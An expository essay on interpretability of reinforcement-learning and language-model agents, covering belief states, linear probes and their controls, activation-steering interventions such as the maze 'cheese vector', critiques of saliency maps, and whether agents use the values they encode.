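An agent is given one of two kinds of sealed box. The first kind always holds half a unit of reward, and the second is equally likely to hold a whole unit or nothing. The agent sees a label identifying its box, and then the label disappears. Either kind is worth 0.5 at this point. Then a light comes on, which happens only when the box isn't empty. The first kind is still worth 0.5, but the second is now worth 1. To get both values right, the agent has to remember which kind of box it has, not just the number 0.5, even though it learns only from reward.

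The environment here is partially observable, which means that the present observation doesn't settle what state the environment is in. The correct value then depends on the whole history of observations and actions. A belief state compresses that history without losing anything relevant to value. It assigns a probability to each possible state of the environment, given everything observed so far. After an action a and a new observation o, the belief b changes to

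b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum carries the old probabilities forward according to how the environment changes. The factor in front raises the probability of states in which the new observation was likely. The ∝ means we rescale the results to add up to 1.

Starkweather and colleagues published an experiment in 2017 that gives a simple example. Mice smelled an odour, and a drop of liquid usually followed 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version of the task, 10% of trials ended without a reward, and nothing told the mouse which trials these were. While the mouse waits, there are two possibilities: the reward is on its way or it isn't. Just after the odour, their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose nothing has happened by the time half of the rewards would have arrived. That observation has a probability of 0.5 if the reward is coming and 1 if it isn't. The kind of trial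 doesn't change during the wait, so the sum leaves the old probabilities as they were, and the new probability of a reward is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The probability that a reward is still coming falls to 0.47 by the time nine tenths of the rewards would have arrived, and to zero after 2.8 seconds. The value of waiting is the average value of the two kinds of trial, weighted by their probabilities. If a trial with a reward on its way is worth 0.8 and an empty one 0.1, then waiting is worth about 0.67 at the halfway point.

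The dopamine responses fit this account. The longer the mouse had waited, the smaller its response to the reward in the version where the reward always came, and the larger its response in the version with omissions. When a reward is certain, a long wait makes it more imminent, so its arrival is less surprising. When it might be omitted, a long wait suggests that it isn't coming, so its arrival is more surprising. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, found further evidence in mice that had learned to expect either small or large rewards. The dopamine response to rare intermediate rewards did not simply rise with their size, which is what one would expect if the mice were inferring which of the two situations they were in.

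### Networks trained only on value

The update rule requires the probabilities with which the environment changes state and produces observations, and a model-free agent has no component that learns them. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested whether recurrent networks trained only to estimate value still develop something like a belief state.

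Every 200 milliseconds of simulated time, each network received two inputs, the presence or absence of an odour and the amount of reward. It updated a hidden layer of 50 units and gave a weighted sum of their activations as its value estimate. The researchers trained 12 networks on each version of the mouse task, using prediction errors to adjust all the weights. They treated each time step of a wait as a separate state, so the belief state consisted of 25 numbers, while the training target was a single number.

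After training, the networks' prediction errors were almost identical to those of a model that computed the belief state exactly. Hennig and colleagues then fitted a linear function from the activations to the beliefs and tested it on new trials. In the version with omissions, it explained 67% of the variance in the beliefs, compared with 41% for the same networks before training. Without omissions, the figures were 61% and 38%.

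The researchers also compared how the activations and the beliefs changed over time. Between trials, a network's activity typically settled at a resting point. An odour moved it away, and it later returned. The last possible moment for a reward was 14 time steps after the odour, so a correct belief should return to "between trials" then. Networks trained with omissions returned to rest at about that time, while all the networks trained without them took longer.

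Two further experiments complicate the result. Hennig and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 2 to 100 units. Two units were enough to estimate value, but beliefs were much harder to read from networks that small. They also gave some networks random connections of a carefully chosen strength and trained only the weights of the final sum.

| Network | Value estimates | Beliefs readable by a linear function | Activity lasts longer after an odour than after a reward |
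|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units, fully trained | accurate | yes | yes |
| 2 units, fully trained | accurate | much less | yes |
| 50 units, random connections, trained output | nearly as accurate | yes | no |

Correct beliefs have the property in the last column, because a reward can come up to 14 steps after an odour, while the next trial can begin 10 steps after a reward. In the random networks, activity took about 200 steps to die away after either event. Their long, complicated response to an odour differs at each moment, and a weighted sum of many units' responses can match almost any function of the time since the odour. Such a sum could therefore recover beliefs even from networks whose hidden layers had learned nothing. The timing of the activity was better evidence that training had shaped it.

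The networks in these experiments took no actions, and the correct value was always a linear function of the belief. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) had already studied networks that learn action values and choose moves. In one of its tasks, a sign at the start of a 50-square corridor shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end. The agent has to remember the sign the whole way and keep track of its position.

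Lambrechts and colleagues measured the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief, which is the number of bits that the hidden state provides about the belief. The maximum in this maze was 6.67 bits, because there were 102 equally likely states. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. When the researchers added variables that drifted at random and did not affect reward, information about them fell during training, while information about position and treasure rose. The networks seem to have kept the part of the belief state useful for choosing actions.

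*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a linear recurrent memory can exactly reproduce the numbers from which the belief can be calculated, provided that the hidden state changes deterministically. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* (Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues, 2025) addresses the concern that a brain could not plausibly use the training method of Hennig and colleagues. A simpler method, which sends prediction errors back through fixed random connections, still produced better value estimates than an untrained network did. The main measure was the accuracy of the values, so the result is better evidence of how a brain could train such a network than of what the network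 encodes.

Reward does not always teach a network the hidden state. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) describes a task in which 0s and 1s appear one at a time. The agent chooses about half of them, the rest are random, and it gets a reward if the final number of 1s is even. The agent sees every symbol, so the task tests memory rather than reasoning under uncertainty. When Allchin trained a recurrent network directly on the correct answers, it kept track of the count perfectly. With a weak reinforcement-learning algorithm, the same kind of network did no better than random play, and the count could not be read from it, even after five times as much training. PPO did better, but less than half of the information about the count could be read from the network.

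Counting is hard partly because different states never merge. If an agent loses track of whether the count is even, it can't recover that information from later symbols. Allchin tested 103 new tasks with this property, and in 86 of them the trained network failed to encode the state. Most of these networks also earned little reward. A few scored well without encoding the state, so a high score alone doesn't prove that an agent encodes it.

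### Fitting a probe

All of these studies except the proof and the work on random feedback depend on reading a known quantity from a network's activations. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple function that they train after training the network. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the procedure for networks that control robots, and it is much the same elsewhere.

Suppose we want to know whether a robot's network encodes its distance from a charger. We run the trained robot in a simulator and record the activations of one layer, h, along with the true distance at each moment. Without changing the network, we then find the weights w and constant c that bring w·h + c closest to the true distance. Finally, we test the formula on episodes not used to fit it. We should split the data by episode, because neighbouring moments are nearly identical and a random split would put near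 copies on both sides. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which probes a puzzle-solving agent for plans, uses separate sets of levels for fitting and testing.

If the target is a category, raw accuracy can mislead. If the agent spends 60% of its time in one state, always guessing that state would be right 60% of the time. Allchin therefore reports how much of the possible improvement over this baseline a probe achieves. For a probe that is right 80% of the time, this is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or half.

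A probe can score well on new episodes for several reasons, and researchers use control experiments to rule out the alternatives. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network shows how much is readable before the agent learns anything. In the mouse task, the probe already scored 41% on the untrained network, so only the rise to 67% counts as an effect of training.

Comparing a probe fitted to the hidden layer with one fitted to the raw input shows whether the network does more than pass its input along. In a video game, for example, the pixels already contain the ball's position. For recurrent networks, the natural comparison is a probe fitted to the current observation. If the hidden state predicts the target better, it must contain information from earlier time steps.

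Researchers can also shuffle the labels, which pairs each activation with the wrong distance, and refit the probe. Its score should drop to chance. If it doesn't, the original score may reflect uneven labels or a leak between the fitting and test data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses shuffled and random beliefs to check probes of language models.

A probe may compute information itself instead of reading it from the agent's hidden state. For example, a large neural network that received a list of all the 0s and 1s so far could learn to count them, so its success would not show that the agent had counted them. A linear probe could not do this, so most researchers use only linear probes. They can also assign arbitrary labels to inputs and test whether the probe learns those too. If it does, it is powerful enough to memorise. However, a linear probe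 can miss information that the network stores in another form. Mutual information has the opposite weakness, because it includes information that would be hard for the rest of the network to extract.

### Searching for value in a policy network

A critic outputs its value estimate directly, so no probe is needed to find it. It is less clear whether a separate actor network also contains a value estimate. In theory, it doesn't need one. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The ideal actor for this task needs only two internal states, one for each action, no matter how much the expected reward varies between production runs.

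Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, looked for an estimate of a state's value inside agents they had trained with PPO to play Pong against each other. They wanted a method that didn't need labels, so they used the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. If we show a network the same moment from each player's side, the two values should be equal and opposite. They fitted a probe to satisfy this condition as closely as possible, with an extra term that stopped it from always outputting zero.

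The method found value in the late layers of the critic. In the actor, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. These features also reverse when the sides are swapped, so the condition doesn't single out value. The researchers could find value in the actor only with a supervised probe trained to match the critic's output.

They present the work as an initial exploration and acknowledge several gaps. They didn't measure numerically how well the probes matched either the true discounted reward or the agent's own value estimate. They also didn't properly test a correction that might have removed the two ball features, or examine their agents whose actor and critic shared layers. The critic was also a poor source of labels, since it mostly rated the game as even until the ball had passed a player. A probe could match such labels fairly well just by detecting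 that the ball had gone past.

Garcin and colleagues provide better measurements. They trained PPO agents on video games with randomly generated levels, and calculated value from the rewards the agents later received, not from the critic's estimates. When the actor and critic were separate networks, the actor's features carried 37% more information about value than a shared network's features did, and the critic's carried 41% more. Real actors therefore don't behave like the ideal one on the assembly line. But these figures are relative to a shared network, and we can't tell from them whether the actor computes value or just encodes features of the game that predict it.

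Results from other architectures vary. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) fits linear probes for V(s) to a network that learns new mazes from a record of its past experience, and finds no signature of value-based learning. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) finds that a small probe of a language-model policy's hidden states can predict expected reward about as well as a separate critic the same size as the policy, and often better.

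A value can be read out of an agent that was never trained on reward. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reports probes of robot controllers trained only to imitate recorded actions. The probes predicted how well an attempt would turn out, even among attempts at the same task and time step, so they weren't just measuring elapsed time. The paper doesn't claim that these controllers contain a true value function. Their hidden states may encode things that make success likely, such as a firm grip on an object, simply because the controller needs that information to choose its next movement.

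### Positions and objects

A policy network can encode information about objects in its environment, such as the ball in Pong. More recent studies have looked for such information in agents that observe only part of their environment at a time.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies a simulated drone that must avoid up to ten other aircraft. Linear probes of its recurrent actor recovered the drone's position with scores of 0.80 to 0.86 and the distance to the nearest intruder with a score of 0.72. The hidden state also retained information no longer in the current observation.

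The drone's next action scored highest, at 0.91, as expected, since the network chooses the action from the same hidden state. The information about the action in that state makes the other scores harder to interpret. If the drone always turned sharply when an intruder was near, a probe could predict the distance fairly well from information about the turn alone. A stricter test would compare moments when the drone took the same action but the intruder was at different distances.

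In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built a larger environment, in which an agent forages for food and water while avoiding predators. The arena is 96 by 96 squares, but the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window. It receives reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. Agents trained with PPO and a recurrent layer of 512 units explored new arenas in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food.

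To see what the recurrent layer encoded, the researchers fitted linear probes to predict how far the agent's past and future positions were from its present one. They fitted the probes on the first three quarters of each episode, tested them on the last quarter, and compared their errors with those of a guess based on average displacement.

Some of their agents, however, were also trained to output their position relative to the starting point. Finding position in these agents' hidden states is therefore weak evidence about what agents can learn from reward alone. Agents trained without this objective did worse in large arenas, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues attributed to the agents' inability to predict where they were. These agents still performed well in small arenas, so they could forage without an accurate record of their coordinates.

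### From readable information to content

A probe that passes its controls shows that a layer carries information about the target in an accessible form, and that training helped put it there. This is not enough for content on accounts of representation that require more than information. The researcher adds the probe, and the agent's own later layers may not use the information it decodes. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports an example in language-model agents, whose hidden states encode the values of actions without determining which action the agents choose.

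In the random networks that Hennig and colleagues studied, training did not shape the hidden activity, but it did select the weights that turn this activity into a value estimate. It selected them because the activity correlated with time since the odour. On Dretske's account, that could be enough to give the activity a function and therefore content, although only about what the trained output uses. The same argument would not apply to the other beliefs that a researcher's probe can extract.

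A successful probe also doesn't show which of several correlated quantities a state represents. In the corridor, distance and value vary together, so a probe for distance would succeed even in a network that encoded only value. More data from the same corridor would not separate the two, but changing the size of the reward would, because that changes the values but not the distances. In one process covered in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, the belief state and the probabilities of the next symbol are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe could tell them apart.

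The choice of target also determines what counts as a mistake. Halfway through an empty trial in the mouse task, a network might encode a probability of 0.82 that a reward is coming. The network is wrong if its activations represent that a reward is coming, but right if they represent the probability of one given the evidence. Probes for the true state and for the belief can both succeed on the same activations, so their success doesn't show which of the two the network represents.

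Both targets are also categories that the researcher chose. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) propose in *States as goal-directed concepts* that an agent's states are groups of experiences that are equally good for its goal, and that these groups need not match how an observer would divide the environment. Lambrechts and colleagues' finding that information about irrelevant variables faded fits this proposal, though some of that information remained. A probe might therefore recover position from distinctions that the network makes for other reasons.

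Checking that the same readout works in new conditions makes this less likely. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires that stable "bridge principles" connect an internal model to its target. A probe that worked only on familiar episodes would be a poor candidate for such a principle. Lambrechts and colleagues did a related check by testing their networks on histories with more random moves than usual. Information about the belief still increased over training, but it was lower the more random the moves were.

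Even a stable probe makes errors, and their source is hard to identify. If a probe places the robot two squares from its true position, the network may have misrepresented the position, or the probe may have misread a correct representation. The robot's behaviour can help distinguish these cases. If it heads for the charger as though it were where the probe places it, the mistake is probably in the network. A more direct test is to change the activations so that the probe reads a different position, and check whether the robot changes course.

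## Whether the agent uses what it encodes

Suppose a probe can accurately read a robot's distance from its charger in one layer of the robot's network, but the weights leading out of that layer cancel the pattern that encodes the distance. The robot would then behave the same way whatever distance the layer encoded. The pattern represents something for the robot only if a state can have content that the robot doesn't use.

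### Content without use

On most theories, whether the agent uses a pattern matters to whether the pattern represents anything. Some of the teleological theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hold that a state's content depends on the functions of the systems that use it. On these theories the robot's pattern has no content, because no later process succeeds or fails by relying on it. A theory based on the functions of the systems that produce a state could allow the pattern content, provided that training gave the earlier layers the function of making it. But training preserves weights for their effects on the output, so it could hardly have given the layers that function if the pattern never affected the output.

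The philosopher Robert Cummins opposes this whole approach. In *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008), he argues that nearly all current theories of content are "use theories", and that they make scientific explanations vacuous. The worry is roughly that if a state has its content because the system uses it in a certain way, the content can't explain why the system uses it that way. In *Representation and unexploited content*, Cummins and his colleagues add that a representation can have content that the system can't currently exploit, and that cognitive science needs to allow for this.

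The robot example shows why someone might agree with Cummins. Suppose the robot's engineers want it to beep faster as it nears the charger, and they train only a new output on top of the old layers. The robot learns quickly because the old layers already encode its distance from the charger. On Cummins's view, it has learned to exploit content it already had. On a use theory, the pattern that encodes the distance gained its content when the new output began to rely on it, although the pattern itself did not change.

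That result is odd, but a use theorist can explain the quick learning just as well by saying that the information was already available. Error is harder to explain without use. Suppose the pattern for four metres occurs when the charger is five metres away, and no process relies on the pattern. It is then unclear why the pattern should count as a mistake about the charger and not an accurate record of something else. Someone who believes in unexploited content needs something other than use to set the standard of correctness, such as shared structure, which has its own difficulties.

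Both sides can agree that a state explains the robot's behaviour only if the behaviour depends on it, and researchers can test that.

### Changing an internal state

A network computes its output layer by layer, so researchers can intervene partway through. They run it on an observation up to a chosen layer, replace that layer's activations h with altered activations h′, and run the remaining layers with the weights unchanged. If the output changes, the later layers depend on what the researchers altered.

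The simplest way to make h′ is to set one or more activations to a chosen number, often zero. Another is to run the network on a different situation and copy some of its activations into the present one, which researchers call patching or resampling. They can also add a direction, so that h′ = h + αv, where v is a list of numbers as long as h and α sets the strength of the push. A common choice for v is the average activation in one kind of situation minus the average in another. (The plans of the puzzle-solving agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also change under interventions.)

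In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried all of these on an agent trained by reward. Other researchers had used PPO to train the network to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching it. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

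A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. By inspecting these grids, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that became active where the cheese was. They then tested the network in 200 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Replacing the activations in the eleven channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's most probable move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the later layers use the location of the cheese, and the 11% suggests that these channels also carry something else that affects the choice.

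Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to 5.5 often made the network head for the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers removed the cheese and measured the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to the target square. Over all the squares of 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

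For the third kind of intervention, they computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. By contrast, adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that the vector carries information about where the cheese is. If it instead represented how strongly the network pursues cheese, adding it should have made the network seek cheese more.

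The eleven channels that Mini and colleagues call representations of a goal seem to be more a record of where the cheese is than an instruction to go there. When the researchers copied the channels from a maze with cheese far from the top-right corner, the network did not head for the new location, just as it often fails to go to real cheese in such places. An instruction should have sent it there, whereas if the channels only record the location, later layers could determine whether the network goes there.

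Researchers have since applied similar methods to robots. *RoboIRS* (2026) derives a vector from a robot policy's successful and failed attempts and adds it to the policy's activations. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a robot policy before and after training on reward, and adds the resulting shift in activations to the earlier version. On one set of tasks this raised the success rate from 95.4% to 98.8%, close to the 99.2% that reward training achieved. On two other sets it recovered 50% and 60% of the improvement from reward training. The shift therefore affects behaviour, but a vector that improves performance could contain many things at once, and the improvement doesn't show what they are.

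### States the network never produces

An intervention can also produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three popular kinds of intervention often put networks into states they don't otherwise reach. For example, suppose that all the natural states of two activations lie on or inside a circle of radius r, with one state at the circle's rightmost point and another at its top. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle.

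The main worked example is a small network that answers A or B. Four activations feed three units, and each unit outputs zero unless its weighted input is high enough. The network answers A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. To change the answer from B to A, a researcher adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the four activations.

| State | Four activations | Outputs of the three units | Sum |
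|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the network's answer from B to A. But in case 1 the edit works through the third unit, which adds the first two activations and subtracts the other two. That unit is inactive in all four natural states, so the network never arrives at A this way on its own. A researcher who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that she had found how the network normally arrives at A.

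An unnatural state is harmless if the later layers ignore the unnatural part. It can also be harmless in the situations the researcher tests but change the output in others, which is harder to detect. Grant and colleagues trained their interventions to stay closer to natural states, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes another approach, in which edits follow the curved surface where the natural states lie instead of moving in a straight line.

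The maze experiments are open to the same doubt. Mini and colleagues chose the value of 5.5 for its effect, after trying different sizes on one maze. Copying activations avoids invented numbers, but it combined eleven channels from one maze with the other 117 from another, and it's possible that no real maze produces that combination. The conclusion is more secure because the different interventions agree and because the copied location affected the network much as real cheese does.

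Any large enough disturbance might also change behaviour. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests for this by comparing the effect of zeroing selected features of a robot policy with that of zeroing random ones. For one part of the policy, it attributes the loss of performance to broad sensitivity to interference, not to the particular events the features were supposed to track.

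### The earlier warning about saliency maps

Researchers who studied game-playing agents had encountered a version of this problem when altering input images. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It can be made by blurring a small region, measuring how much the output changes, and repeating this across the image. Blurring is also an intervention, and it can give the network an input it never normally receives, since the game would never draw a blurred patch.

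*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 46 claims about agents that researchers had made using saliency maps, drawn from 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game itself, so that the game drew a normal image of the new situation. One explanation concerned Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel shows up brightly on saliency maps, which was explained as the agents having learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the brightness did not reliably move with it, but varied with the tunnel's position.

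In Amidar, a game in which the player covers a maze of passages while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure. When the researchers froze the score, made it count down, or changed it at random, the agents earned less reward, so the display affected their behavior. The maps looked much the same throughout, even though some changes reduced the agents' reward far more than others. Moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness, although they had seemed to become brighter as they approached.

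Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. Practice has changed only partly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats the maps as a major category of explanation and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) introduces VisionMask, which generates such maps, and scores them for faithfulness to the agent's decisions in six environments. But *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most studies still inspect a few maps from a single agent by eye, and identifies only two earlier studies that analysed them systematically.

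### When an intervention has no effect

A failed intervention can also mislead. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) studied a small network that guides an agent across a grid, where an upper and a lower route lead to the same goal. Without intervention, the agent took the upper route 43% of the time. They tried to raise this by adding a direction calculated in the usual way, by subtracting the average activation on the lower route from the average on the upper, but the rate stayed about the same, at 41%.

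The reason is that the agent's observation at the fork is the same whichever way it is about to go, so its activations are the same and their difference is zero. The direction therefore comes entirely from activations on squares the agent reaches after it has chosen. A probe could easily identify the agent's route from those later activations, but adding the same information at the fork did not affect the choice.

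Poupart and colleagues got better results by calculating how each activation affects the log probability of the chosen action, and weighting this by how desirable the resulting route was. This is the policy gradient, applied to activations instead of weights. Adding the direction it gave raised use of the upper route to 82%. But a method designed to find directions that change an action will tend to find one, whatever the network represents. Poupart and colleagues therefore caution that a direction's effect on behaviour does not establish what it means.

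### Language models that encode better actions than they choose

The most direct test of whether agents use the values they encode comes from language models. *Represented but Not Used*, by Yuzhang Luo, Liangming Pan and colleagues, studies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B as agents in two tasks. In Grid, the model moves through a five-by-five grid towards a known goal. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell it has seen so far. In WebShop, the model searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits an instruction. Its final reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how well its purchase matches the instruction.

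The models often got stuck. In Grid, the smaller Qwen model reached the goal in only 12.6% of episodes and went back and forth between the same actions in 81.2%. A linear probe on its internal states still recovered all 25 cells about 80% of the time, including which ones had not yet been observed, so the model did not get stuck for lack of an encoded map.

To find out whether the models also encoded which actions were better, Luo and colleagues had to define the value of an action for each task. In Grid, they used

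V(s,a) = −d(s_a, g)

where s_a is the cell that the action leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest path between them on the map as the model knows it, with unseen cells counted as free. This value does not depend on how the model would behave afterwards. In WebShop, the value of clicking on a product does. The researchers let the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the final rewards. They left out searches, because the model can type anything into the search box.

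They fitted linear probes to activations recorded before the model began its answer. For each decision, they checked whether the probe and the model each preferred the better action. In Grid, only the probe was right in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model, and only the model was right in 0.1% to 1.8%. In WebShop, only the probe was right in 39.8% to 43.9%, and only the model was right in 8.3% to 12.7%.

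The gap between the probe and the model is large, but the comparison favours the probe because the researchers trained it on correct values and left the model unchanged. The probe might also compute a ranking that the model never computes. To check for this, the researchers compared the probe with simple rules, such as preferring the cell the fewest rows and columns from the goal. The probe did well even where an obstacle made that rule fail. A comparison with an untrained network would also have been useful.

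Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the encoded values. They first shifted the activations along the direction the probe used to read value, far enough that the probe's reading should change by a chosen amount. This had little effect on the models' preferences in any layer. Larger shifts along the same direction helped in some layers, but not consistently.

They had more success with a method they call Natural Value Transport. For Grid, they took pairs of prompts that differed in whether one cell was free or blocked, and recorded how the activations and the decoded action values changed together. For WebShop, they compared pairs of products. They then fitted a matrix B so that

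change in activations ≈ B × change in value

and used B to calculate what to add for a desired change in value. In the later layers, this shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently. Random directions of the same size did not reproduce the pattern, and neither did a scrambled version of the method.

The direction along which a probe reads value can differ from the direction that changes behaviour. Suppose one activation equals the value plus some background quantity n, another equals n alone, and the next layer adds the two together. A probe can read the value perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Moving the activations along that direction leaves their sum unchanged, so steering has no effect on the next layer. But when the value rises by 1 and n stays fixed, the activations move along (1, 0) and their sum rises by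 1, so the next layer does depend on the value. Weak results from probe steering are therefore poor evidence that a network does not use a quantity.

This also qualifies the paper's title. If activation changes associated with value shift the models' preferences, the models do not entirely ignore the values they encode, although their choices reflect those values less reliably than they could. This conclusion holds only if the activation changes represent value. In Grid, a pair of prompts that changes an action's value also changes which cell is blocked, so the fitted direction may also carry information about obstacles. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the two prompts may differ in more than value.

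Finally, they used the probe to pick the better action and the natural direction to push the model towards it throughout an episode.

| Task | Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, success rate | Qwen 7B | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Grid, success rate | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Grid, success rate | Qwen 32B | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| WebShop, mean reward | Qwen 7B | 0.473 | 0.501 |
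| WebShop, mean reward | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, mean reward | Qwen 32B | 0.358 | 0.452 |

All six results improved. In Grid, the researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the best valid move according to the probe, so this correction may have caused some of the improvement there.

### What carries over to agents trained by reward

These agents are language models that Luo and colleagues did not train on either task, so they had no training to connect the values they encode in Grid or WebShop with the actions they choose there. An agent trained on its task by reward might learn that connection, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often such an agent would ignore what it encodes.

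A Q-learning agent takes whichever action has the highest estimated value, so its output can't rate one action highest while the agent takes another. Its hidden layers could still contain information that would have improved those estimates. A policy-gradient agent could encode that one action is best and take another, but training should tend to close this gap. If a weighted sum of a late layer's activations could recover an accurate ranking of actions, a small change to the final weights would increase reward, and training moves the weights in that direction.

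That pressure exists only in situations that occur during training. The maze network appears to encode the location of cheese that it then ignores. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so heading for the corner usually brought the agent close to it, and reward did little to teach the network what to do about cheese elsewhere. This is a similar failure in an agent trained by reward, although the neglected information is a location rather than a value.

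Neither an accurate probe nor a failed attempt to change the agent's behavior by shifting its activations along the probe's direction settles whether the agent uses the information. This is equally true of both kinds of agent.

### The critic

An actor-critic agent uses its value estimates to learn but not to choose actions. Where the actor and critic are separate networks, editing the critic's output can change the agent's behavior only through learning, by altering the prediction errors that train the actor. "It went left because it expected more reward there" therefore wrongly describes what happens inside the agent when it moves, although earlier value estimates may explain why it tends to go left.

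Even within learning, the effect of an error in the critic's value depends on how that value is used. At the fork in the passage, a wrong V(s) made learning more erratic without misdirecting the actor, whereas a wrong V(s′) taught it the wrong action. The choice of baseline, which is the role V(s) plays, also made little difference in the two-route grid. The agent took the upper route 82% of the time when Poupart and colleagues calculated their steering direction with no baseline, 82% with a simple average and 81% with a fitted estimate for each state. Researchers could separate the two uses in a full actor-critic agent by changing the critic's value in only one of the two places it appears in the prediction-error formula.

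If engineers keep a critic after training but no longer run it, it has no current consumer, although its training may still give it the function of producing values that match returns. It would gain a consumer if someone started using it, for example to warn an operator when the agent is likely to fail.

The test is harder when the actor and critic share layers. Editing a feature that feeds both may change the action and the value estimate together, even if the change in the estimate did not cause the change in the action. Saliency maps have the same problem. Atrey and colleagues studied actor-critic agents and used one colour for regions that affected the choice of action and another for regions that affected the estimate of reward. A region that affects only the estimate does not influence the agent's next action.

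The actor might also compute values of its own, since Garcin and colleagues found information about value in its features. To test whether the actor uses value itself, researchers would have to change the encoded value without changing the encoded positions and objects. The pairs of prompts in Grid did not isolate value, because blocking a cell changed the map as well as the values.

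## Whether value estimates contain a model of the environment

Blocking a cell in Grid changed the values of actions because it changed where those actions could lead. Values always depend on the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. It may therefore be possible to infer the effects of an agent's actions from the values it has learned. If so, a model-free agent would contain a model of its environment in at least one sense, although nobody trained it to predict the next state.

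### Different mazes with the same values

Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of 1 for entering goal A, and the discount is 0.9. One of its actions leads to a neighbouring cell, either x or y. Both cells are two steps from A, so each has a value of 0.9, and the action is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 whichever cell it leads to. An agent with perfect values for A therefore stores the same values in either case, and no analysis of those values can show which cell the action leads to.

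Different dynamics can produce exactly the same values, a property researchers call value equivalence. Some model-based agents make use of this. MuZero, which plays Go and chess, learns a model that has to predict the values correctly but doesn't have to represent anything else about the game.

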